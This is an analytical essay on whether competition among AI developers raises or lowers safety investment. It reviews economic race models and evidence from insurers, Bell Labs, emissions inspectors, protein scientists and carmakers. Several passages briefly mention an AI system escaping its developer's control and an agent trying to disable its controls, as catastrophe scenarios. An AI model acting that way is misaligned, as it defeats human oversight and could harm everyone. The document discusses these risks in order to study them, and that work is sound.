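### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider bears no accident costs in the main model, so its only reason to invest in safety is that clients will pay more for a safer AI. Each client negotiates a fee separately, taking everyone else's fee as given, and the two sides split the gain from using the AI according to their bargaining power. Suppose the provider gets 40% of that gain. A safety improvement worth 100 to the clients would then earn the provider 40, so it would not make the improvement if it cost 60. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the remaining 20, but because they negotiate separately, none of them has a reason to pay for an improvement that would also benefit the others.

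As long as the clients do some safety training of their own, the provider invests less than would maximise the industry's profit. If the provider does all the safety training, it can invest either more or less than that amount, because competition makes clients value safety more than the industry as a whole does. More clients also give the provider more reason to invest, since one round of training helps them all. Total safety investment therefore tends to fall at first as the number of clients grows, then rise once the provider's share of it is large enough.

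Regulation can correct part of this. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for clients never reduces anyone's safety investment and can lead the provider to invest more. If the standard is too strict, however, clients may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market. If a regulator only moves existing liability for accidents from the clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's safety investment changes.

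### Several providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mainly providers in this model, so the result about competing clients applies to their rivalry only by analogy. Tsoy discusses rival providers in an appendix. Providers first match with clients, perhaps at random, and each client can then threaten to switch. The threat lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. In this model, ending competition among AI companies would make their products more expensive but no less safe.

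That conclusion depends heavily on the order of events. Clients choose a provider before the providers invest in safety, so a provider cannot win clients by being safer. The argument that rivalry encourages safety relies on providers being able to do so. The appendix also does not explore an effect that the main model implies. A provider invests more when it serves more clients, so dividing the same clients among several providers should give each of them less reason to invest. A single provider would spread the cost of its safety work over the whole market.

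Switching providers also has to be difficult. Otherwise, Tsoy notes, price competition would eliminate providers' gains from serving clients, and they would exit the market until only one remained. Clients could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This option lowers the provider's fees without changing its safety investment, but clients that took it would generally end up with less safety training in total, because no upstream provider would be adding to it.

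In all of these versions, safety investment means buying more training data, and the data never makes the AI less useful. The models include no release date, so no firm has to choose between testing for another month and releasing first. We can therefore learn little from them about how carefully firms develop AI, and nothing about whether firms publish safety research. Tsoy also assumes that the clients are alike and that the AI does not drive any of them out of business.

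Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become less common as training data grows. This limit is sensible because fines and lost customers can't cost a company more than everything it owns. A company worth a trillion dollars has little financial reason to spend more on preventing a ten-trillion-dollar disaster than on preventing a one-trillion-dollar disaster, since either would bankrupt it.

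## Models in which one firm's mistake harms every firm

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, for which the incentives are different. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and did damage across the world, careful companies would suffer along with the careless one. This is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that harms every firm, whichever one causes it. A firm that spends money to reduce it protects its rivals as much as itself, and may fall behind them.

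*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) is an early mathematical model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be so powerful that each badly wants to finish first. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions reduce its chance of winning. Only one team succeeds, and the chance of disaster depends on that team's precautions. In this model, more teams and greater enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

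Surprisingly, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another. This complicates the case for publishing test results, because a system card usually reports what a model can do as well as how safe it is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that this knowledge can have two opposing effects. Firms that discover they are far apart compete less, while firms that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect dominates only if a small lead greatly increases a firm's chance of winning. Otherwise, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities leaves people better off.

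### How the number of rivals matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry with a fixed pool of resources that firms spend on speed or safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. In the model, extra rivals are dangerous because when more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed and less into safety.

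The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the risk of disaster. With more firms than that, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

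Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm if no disaster follows, a disaster is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 60% whoever wins. The winner can expect 40 − 60, or −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues can expect −60, so it is better off staying in the race. A firm in this position could sincerely ask for regulation while racing as fast as it can, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may explain some of the industry's calls for common rules.

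Giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer when it arrives, since firms can invest in safety as well as speed. With many firms, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore improve safety when many firms compete but reduce it when few do. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

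Consolidation, in which firms merge or leave, can help in some versions of the model. So can a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, even though it adds a competitor. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. A private firm that convincingly committed to going slowly could have a similar effect, because its rivals should slow down in response. The public project would work alongside the companies, unlike the nationalised project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

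*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same authors alone, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, competitors choose how tightly to restrict a technology that becomes stronger and more dangerous as they loosen the restrictions. At some level of strength the technology destroys everyone, but nobody knows what that level is. Only the loosest restrictions affect the danger, so a competitor more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the competitors therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose they are.

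A single developer would be safer than several, but two rivals can be worse than ten. With many competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins. Polborn's condition for a shared level of restrictions to last can be written as

α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε,

where N is the number of players and π is the value of winning to the keenest player, compared with a loss of 1 from disaster. The number α measures how much a stronger product improves the chance of winning, and ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival if a player loosens its restrictions by 1%. If α is 1 and π is 0.5, the left side is 0.10 with two players, 0.07 with five and 0.04 with ten. The temptation to loosen the restrictions falls as players join. (Two is the worst number only if π is below 1. If the keenest player valued winning more than it feared disaster, three players would be worse than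 two.)

The two models therefore make different predictions about an industry that shrinks from five firms to two. In the 2026 model the change should make AGI safer, while in the 2025 model it could make the remaining firms more reckless. The models differ because safety uses up resources in the 2026 model, whereas the only drawback of restrictions in the 2025 model is reduced strength. Real safety work takes staff and computing power, and it sometimes also makes a product less capable. In both models, though, the harm from rivalry would end if only one firm were left.

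### When a slowdown can last

In the models so far, firms make each decision once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. They wanted to know when profit-seeking firms would pace AI development, as Amodei has urged, without a government forcing them to.

Each firm in the model can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could strike at any time and end both firms' profits, and the danger may increase the further the firm goes past the threshold. Pacing means both firms move along the threshold at speed g.

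A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at the smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. When both firms race, profits grow at α − β. When both pace, profits grow at g(α − β), so pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces alone loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing. The important comparison is between these losses and the effective hazard, λ, the constant risk of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value it has in the model.

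| Effective hazard | Strategies that can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too, so it will slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up. When the hazard is above the upper cut-off, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader's own position determines the danger.

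Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader may prefer to race forever, because it would lose too much profit waiting for safety to catch up. A slowdown may therefore be easier to begin before safety research has fallen far behind.

Firms can also support pacing if each goes slowly as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after a breach. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this threat can sustain pacing from a tie on the threshold as long as both firms prefer pacing to a race. Rivalry is oddly helpful here, since the threat works only if the other firm can still race.

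The threat is weaker if firms can hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model stays secret inside the company for a fixed lag before release. A firm could race throughout the lag and build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival noticed. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and can survive any lag if the hazard is high enough. In between, it survives only if the lag is short, so firms may gain by letting an outside evaluator see their unreleased models. Openness makes a slowdown easier to sustain in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it could make a race more dangerous. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see by continuing to hold back.

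### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. His model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the main case, half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

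At that pace the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A shared speed rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. The rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, so Gan doesn't assume they care about the public. It allows only 0.06% of compute for capability research. The delay is shorter than that figure suggests because compute doubles every six months, so a slow company has far more of it by the later stages.

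Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the share of compute that racing companies devote to capability research. He then chooses how strongly a head start improves a company's chance of winning, so that the model reproduces that share.

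Two forces make the companies race. The first is the commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A disaster destroys every company's stake, but each of the three companies counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The table shows how much another month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company, or the industry under a common rule, will accept the delay.

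| Case | Hazard a month must remove | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not help a company win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

(A figure of 1% here means that a month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. If cumulative hazard is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H.)

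The racing figure is the sum of 0.25% from a company's desire for earlier profits, 0.5% from its ignoring the hazard it causes for others, and 7.5% from the contest. Gan concludes that neither force alone would produce such a fast race.

The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the racing risk and the common-rule risk. If companies already count all the hazard from their own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at racing speed from 75% to 25%, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. At least inside the model, the claim that the prize drives the race is therefore much less secure than the claim that a common rule would reduce the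 danger.

In Gan's model, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', more companies mean more danger, although Gan gives each company its own compute instead of splitting a pool among them. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. If the race ended by companies failing one at a time, going from three to two would make development slower and safer in Gan's scenario, even though the survivors would still be racing.

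One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single company adopts the very slow pace, the other two cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe drops to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as the one the rule would bring. How rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of the business, and if the prize is small enough, they speed up. A commitment like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend might therefore achieve less than the company making it expects.

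### Open source and audits

Gan finds one other way to slow the companies to the coordinated pace, and it requires no limit on speed. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, which would remove both reasons to race. No company could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer win the prize. Each company's research would also advance every company, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added.

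This kind of publication differs from the safety research that companies now release. The findings that would end the race in the model are the ones companies have most reason to guard, and a company that published them when its rivals didn't would give away its lead. Gan also notes that real releases fall short of the ideal because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what domestic ones publish. So the result doesn't suggest that publishing more safety tests would slow any company down.

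Audits don't slow the race in the model either. Gan applies the model to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, under which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and outside audits. An auditor might persuade companies to devote more compute to safety, but each would still gain as much by arriving early. In the model, if all three companies raised their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be about 4%.

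Companies also race faster if audits make safety research more productive. When each month of research produces 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would be 63% if the companies kept their old pace, but it is 66% because they speed up. Across the cases with more productive research, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, so audits could still be well worth having. Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their job.

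### Who pays for safety research?

These models are much better at explaining why firms hurry than why they do safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same speed whether the firms race, pace or stop. Gan sets safety at 5% of compute in his main case, and when he varies the share, he applies the new one to every company. He has to fix the share because his companies' payoff excludes revenue from customers, so if they could choose, they would move all the compute that serves customers into safety. So neither model can test whether companies do safety research because customers and recruits compare them with rivals.

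In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose how much to spend on safety, but rivalry draws resources away from it.

Other writers argue that a race harms safety research itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that a race would probably take time and resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that researchers would have less time with AI systems at each level of capability, including time to use those systems in the research. It also notes that much safety research consists of measuring risks, and argues that finding a model too dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping. This is slightly overstated, because the company could still add safeguards, but it is a good reason not to judge safety research by its volume.

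If the end of the race gave researchers more time but left them with less money, Gan's equations show how the two changes would compare. Safety knowledge builds up each month at a rate of 0.086 times y, where y depends on the share of compute, s, that goes to safety:

y = ½ + ½√(s/5%).

Gan assumes, without measuring it, that half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated compute. Knowledge lowers the hazard at every later stage, so a year of research multiplies later hazard by e^(−0.086 × 12 × y).

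| Compute for safety research | Speed of learning, y | Later hazard after a year, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 0.21 |

If companies devote the usual share of compute to safety for a year, later hazard falls to 36% of what it would have been. If they devote none, it falls only to 60%, so the remaining hazard is about two-thirds higher. Companies without dedicated safety compute would need two years to learn what they now learn in one.

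A slowdown would have to be long to make up for that. If the companies agreed to extend the takeoff period by a year, from 18 months to 30, and kept safety research at its usual share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%. Gan doesn't consider a slowdown that also ended dedicated safety research, but his equations put the chance of catastrophe in that case at about 86%. The companies would be worse off than if they had kept racing, because they would spend more months with dangerous systems and finish with less knowledge. Without dedicated safety research, the chance over the full 69 months of the common rule would be about 39%, far above 6% but still well below the 75% from racing. The takeoff period would have to last roughly 40 months for the chance to match the racing figure.

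This is an extreme case, because companies that survive a slowdown would still have reason to fear a catastrophe and would probably keep some of their safety teams. It also depends heavily on the half of safety learning that Gan treats as free. Without any safety learning, slowing down would only add to the time at risk, and in his model even a common rule would leave development at full speed.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar weakness. They show that slower safety progress makes pacing harder to sustain. With α still at 2, β at 1, and a hazard of 0.3 whenever the leader is above the threshold, a g of 0.9 gives cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing lasts. If g falls to 0.5, the cut-offs rise to 0.5 and 1, and only racing lasts. A slowdown that removed the companies' reasons to pay for safety research could therefore collapse, because the firms would have to wait longer for safety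 to catch up and each would give up more profit by waiting.

Slower safety progress also makes secrecy more of a problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, taken as constant above the threshold, and a discount rate of 3, firms can sustain pacing with a release lag of up to about 0.61 units of time if g is 0.5, but only about 0.25 if g is 0.4. With the lower g, outside evaluators would have to see new models much sooner for the agreement to hold.

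None of this shows that ending the race would reduce g. Universities, governments and charities also pay for safety research, and companies might do more of it if they had fewer releases to prepare. Customers could also still compare companies under a voluntary slowdown or a common rule. The risk to safety funding seems greater if only one firm is left, or if the money runs out.

Rivalry does more to promote safety in models where an accident harms only the firm responsible, because a safer firm can take customers from its competitors, as in Tsoy's model. In the shared-hazard models, no firm gains customers by making a catastrophe less likely. Both kinds of model can be right because they describe different problems, such as a chatbot that gives bad travel advice in the first case and a system that escapes control in the second.

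In Gan's intermediate case, each company counts all the hazard from its own research. The companies still compete for the prize, but the chance of catastrophe is 33% instead of 75%. Strict liability for accidents would push companies toward counting this hazard, though only up to the amount they could pay.

Some research both serves customers and helps prevent catastrophe. A monitoring system that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files might also catch one that is trying to disable its controls. If rivals pay for the system because customers hate losing files, they also get some protection against catastrophe, and a company without competitors might spend less on it. Competition brings little money to research on dangers that no customer would ever notice, so ending the race would take little away from that research and might give researchers the months they need.

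## Statistical studies of competition, disclosure and corporate science

The models disagree largely because they start from different assumptions, so it helps to look at what firms and scientists have done when they faced more or fewer rivals. Economists have collected data on manufacturers' scientific papers, health insurers, a telephone monopoly, vehicle inspectors, biologists and airlines. None of these studies is about AI safety, and some separate the effect of competition from other influences better than others.

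### Papers that rivals can use

In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer followed 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015. They counted how often a firm's own patents cited its scientific papers and how often its rivals' patents did, since patents list the earlier work they build on. They gave more weight to citations from rivals that sold similar products.

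Firms published more when their own inventors had cited their papers, and less when rivals had. For a firm with about 20 papers a year, one more citation by a rival was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers, and one more citation by the firm itself with about 0.3 more.

A promising field can attract papers and citations from everyone at once, which would hide any discouraging effect of rivals. To address this, Arora and colleagues used tax credits for research and development (R&D). When a credit makes R&D cheaper for rivals, they patent more and so cite more papers, regardless of any change in the science itself. With this method, Arora and colleagues estimated that the discouraging effect of rivals' citations was about twice as large as in a simple comparison. They still don't claim to have proved cause and effect, and the tax credits don't correct the estimated effect of a firm's use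 of its own papers.

This is good evidence that proprietary cost affects what firms publish. Arora and colleagues found that firms whose papers rivals cited often were worth less on the stock market. If firms published mainly to impress customers, regulators and recruits, those firms should have been worth more. Some firms may still gain by impressing these groups, but on average the loss to rivals was larger.

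The data also give some support to the view that competition encourages openness. Firms published about 1.3% more papers when their rivals' stock of papers was 10% larger. This is roughly what Anthropic's "race to the top" would predict, although rivals' papers might also just make further research easier. The total amount that rivals spent on R&D made no clear difference, but rivals' use of a firm's papers did discourage it from publishing.

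Over the same period, American companies shifted their R&D from research toward development. Basic and applied research fell from over 31% of corporate R&D in 1985 to about 20% in 2008. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), patents in 1990 were about as likely to cite a company's own science as its rivals' science, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite rivals' science. In the published version of their study, Arora and colleagues conclude that firms are likely to reduce the share of research in R&D as they become more sensitive to rivals using their science. University research also grew substantially, among other changes, so rivals' use is probably only part of the explanation.

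The study measures research by counting papers, so it cannot distinguish a firm that kept its scientists but stopped publishing from one that closed its laboratory. Its result is therefore better evidence about publication than about research. The science it covers goes into products, so the result applies better to safety methods that a rival could build into its own models than to tests of dangerous capabilities.

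### Health insurers that invited inspection

In *Competition and disclosure incentives*, Jin (2005) directly studied voluntary disclosure by health maintenance organizations (HMOs), American insurers that typically pay only for care from doctors in their own network. Patients find it hard to judge the quality of an HMO's medical care. From 1991, an HMO could ask an independent non-profit body to inspect it, at a cost of $10,000 plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. The inspectors published every result, including failures. An HMO that applied was therefore in much the same position as an AI company that lets outside evaluators publish what they find.

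Jin's data cover 901 HMOs in 3,020 counties from 1991 to 1998. By 1998 only 36% of the HMOs had applied, though they insured 69% of HMO patients. The simplest unravelling models predict that nearly all HMOs would apply if the cost was small, and that the number of competitors would make no difference. Jin compared counties that had many HMOs with counties that had few, and tracked counties as their number of HMOs changed, adjusting for income, health risks, employers and state rules. Each additional competitor made an HMO about 10% less likely to apply for the first time.

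But crowded counties got their first applicant sooner and were more likely to have at least one. Jin's explanation is that HMOs used inspection to stand out. Once some HMOs in a county had been inspected, another might do better by skipping inspection and competing in other ways.

The share of firms that disclose is therefore a poor guide to how much the public learns. If two of five HMOs in one county apply and three of ten do in another, the second county has a lower rate of disclosure but more inspected insurers. Similarly, if the number of AI companies fell, a larger share of them might publish their test results while the total amount of published safety work shrank.

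Jin also found that HMOs with very few competitors had a weak tendency to make the same choice as those competitors, while HMOs with many tended to make the opposite choice. The typical HMO faced about ten competitors in each county by 1998, far more than the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems. If AI companies behave like HMOs with few competitors, one company's decision to publish is more likely to lead others to publish too.

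Jin describes these findings as correlations. HMOs that like to disclose may prefer to move into areas with few competitors, which would produce the same pattern. Her earlier work suggests another reason not to disclose. A favourable rating brought an HMO more Medicare patients, but it also helped other HMOs in the same market, so the insurer that paid for disclosure did not get the whole benefit.

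Disclosure is separate from quality, which competition seems to have done little to improve. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, summarises research finding that HMOs in more competitive markets did not provide better care in 1999, though public reporting of quality did make a difference. In other studies the blog mentions, competition improved patients' satisfaction but not the medical quality of their care. Patients know whether they are satisfied but can rarely tell whether a doctor missed something. AI customers have similar trouble judging the risk of rare failures.

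### Research at a telephone monopoly

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System provided most American telephone service. Regulators controlled its prices, and telephone users in effect paid for its research arm, Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor in 1947. So a company with hardly any competition in its main business did a great deal of research, much of it useful well beyond telephones.

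In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit that accused it of shutting other firms out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement, a consent decree, required Bell to license all its existing patents for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on those patents with ones that built on similar patents owned by other companies. Follow-on innovation from Bell's patents rose and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase at 17% and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

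Patents are public, so other firms could already read about Bell's inventions before 1956. The decree then allowed those firms to use the inventions. The lack of any increase within telecommunications suggests that permission was not enough where Bell still controlled the market, since a newcomer with a better telephone part would have had few buyers except Bell. A sole AI company could likewise publish a method for detecting deception that works only with access to a model's internal workings, and give nobody else that access, so outsiders could do little with the method.

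The Bell study measures how others used the laboratory's inventions. It doesn't compare the laboratory with one that had competitors, so it cannot show that monopoly made Bell more inventive. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, gives better evidence because it compares many American firms in the 1920s and 1930s. Firms were more likely to do scientific research if they worked near the frontier in subjects where American universities were weak, especially if they were large and had few competitors. Such firms could keep more of the benefit. This supports the idea that a sole AI company would have more reason to do safety research, at least when the research also improved its products.

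These older examples weaken the claim that companies need close rivals to do research. They give less reason to expect that companies without close rivals would publish safety research. Bell opened all its existing patents to settle a government lawsuit.

### Inspectors who please their customers

Competition can also make a company less careful when its customers want leniency. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied private garages that test car emissions for New York State. Because the state fixes the price of a test, garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that ought to fail. An owner whose car passes may come back for years of profitable repairs, while owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

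The data cover 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with each additional competitor, roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect was slightly larger after Bennett and colleagues allowed for mileage, location, age and model.

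Several comparisons suggest that competition for customers was responsible:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby.
- Leniency rose more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate.
- Competition had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.
- New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

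One extra competitor adds little cheating compared with the amount that happens anyway. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Reducing the number of garages would therefore have left most of the cheating in place.

Carmakers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of competition and emissions cheating. Because Volkswagen had fitted devices that could detect when a car was being tested, the study used more reliable data than laboratory tests provide. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers, and found that more competition was associated with more cheating.

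In both cases the buyer got what he wanted and other people breathed the pollution. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, the client pays for accidents. Competition often does improve the kinds of quality that customers can see and want. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets kept fuller stocks when they had more competitors. An AI company probably faces both kinds of pressure, since some customers want reliability and others want help with things it should refuse.

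The garages resemble AI evaluators even more closely than they resemble AI companies, because a company that can choose and pay its own evaluator can look for an easy test, as a driver can. If many evaluators compete for that business, their tests could become more lenient even while the AI companies are slowing down. Something like this seems to have happened in finance. Bennett and colleagues note that corporate bond ratings went up after a third rating agency entered the market.

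### Scientists who rush to be first

The studies of garages and insurers concern competition for customers. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) instead studies structural biology, where the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when each project progressed and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Few fields have such an objective measure of whether researchers worked carefully.

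Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein structure looked before anyone solved it, using facts such as how many papers scientists had already written about the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with those at the 10th. The more important structures were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

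Hill and Stein adjusted for the complexity of the proteins, because important ones may be harder to solve, and the results changed little. They also looked at government-funded groups whose mission was to deposit a wide range of structures, and who cared less about being first. Quality fell more with importance among the scientists who were racing than in these groups, which difficulty alone would not explain. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein varied at random how competitive a project sounded. Researchers from several sciences said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when they expected more competition.

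This is the best evidence here that racing itself reduces care. The reward for winning was fairly modest. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams who lost a race were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations. If citations are a fair measure of credit, the losing teams still kept about four-fifths of it. AI companies expect a far larger prize for reaching AGI first.

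Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Redoing a typical structure costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Developers of a dangerous AI system might not get a second attempt. The repeated work also depended on scientists sharing their structures, so others knew what needed improving.

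Only about 20% of the government-funded groups' structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of the others. These groups faced less rivalry and so had less reason to write papers, but they still put the structures themselves in the public archive because their funder told them to. A public AI project could publish in the same way if its government told it to.

### When profits fall

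A race could also end because investors stop funding it, and airlines offer some evidence on how a lack of money affects safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), which Kranton cites, examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and linked lower profits to more accidents and minor safety incidents, particularly at smaller carriers.

Later data, from 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, show a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports Madsen's finding that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. One possible reason is that managers are tempted to trim costs when a few cuts would be enough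 to reach a target, but not when they are hopelessly short of it.

The two studies cover different periods and different sets of airlines, so both could be right. Rose's result suggests that AI companies would take less care as their money ran out. Madsen's suggests that the most dangerous time may come earlier, when a company is just short of the financial targets it promised investors and one quick release would let it meet them. But airlines have to keep flying the same routes each day to stay in business, whereas an AI company short of money could cancel its next training run.

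### From fewer rivals to none

Most of these studies compare more competition with less, and the effect of losing one competitor out of ten may be a poor guide to the effect of losing the last one. Nearly half of the New York facilities had no competitor within 0.2 miles, but their customers could drive a little further. An HMO that was alone in its county still competed with other kinds of health insurance. Customers who wanted to leave the last advanced AI company might have to accept a much weaker product.

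Where there was almost no competition, governments and regulators decided what the organisation should do and share. Governments told the protein groups to deposit their structures. Regulators controlled Bell's prices, and the consent decree made it open its patents to other companies. A sole AI company might do as much research as Bell did, but nothing in these studies suggests that it would share its findings without similar pressure.

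The evidence is more useful for predicting the effects of a common rule or a voluntary slowdown, in which the rivals survive but have less to gain from being first. The protein groups are the closest comparison, because they worked in the same field as the racing scientists and differed mainly in caring less about being first. Their record suggests that AI companies would take more care if being first mattered less. The companies might not publish more, however, because they would still be rivals who could use one another's findings, which is what discouraged the manufacturers from publishing.

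## Case histories from other industries

In an agreement not to improve, competitors promise one another not to make a product better or safer than they have agreed or than the law requires. Firms usually keep these agreements secret, so statistical studies seldom detect them, but court files and company documents have exposed a few. These firms still competed for customers in other ways, as AI companies would under a voluntary slowdown. Other industries have cooperated to make their products or plants safer, with mixed results.

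### Carmakers and smog

In the early 1950s American carmakers learned that their products were a main source of smog. On 1 July 1955 they signed an agreement to license pollution-control patents to one another and exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's opinion in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they also agreed that no company would publish its data or offer a device to the public unless all the others consented. Any one company could therefore keep the others' findings and devices from the public.

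In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, according to the history website The Pop History Dig. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported further charges that the carmakers had fitted some devices only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones, and that they had used their agreement to hold down what they paid for outsiders' patents. If the charge about devices was true, the pressure to improve came from companies outside the agreement. Chrysler replied that such charges would discourage joint work on pollution.

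Before the suit, a grand jury spent eighteen months collecting a great deal of evidence but returned no indictment. The government and the companies then settled the suit. The same court noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that the companies would not accept a settlement that included an admission of liability. The Justice Department kept the grand jury's evidence, and others could obtain it only by showing good cause. The main accusation was never tried, so it is still uncertain how much research the companies' agreement suppressed.

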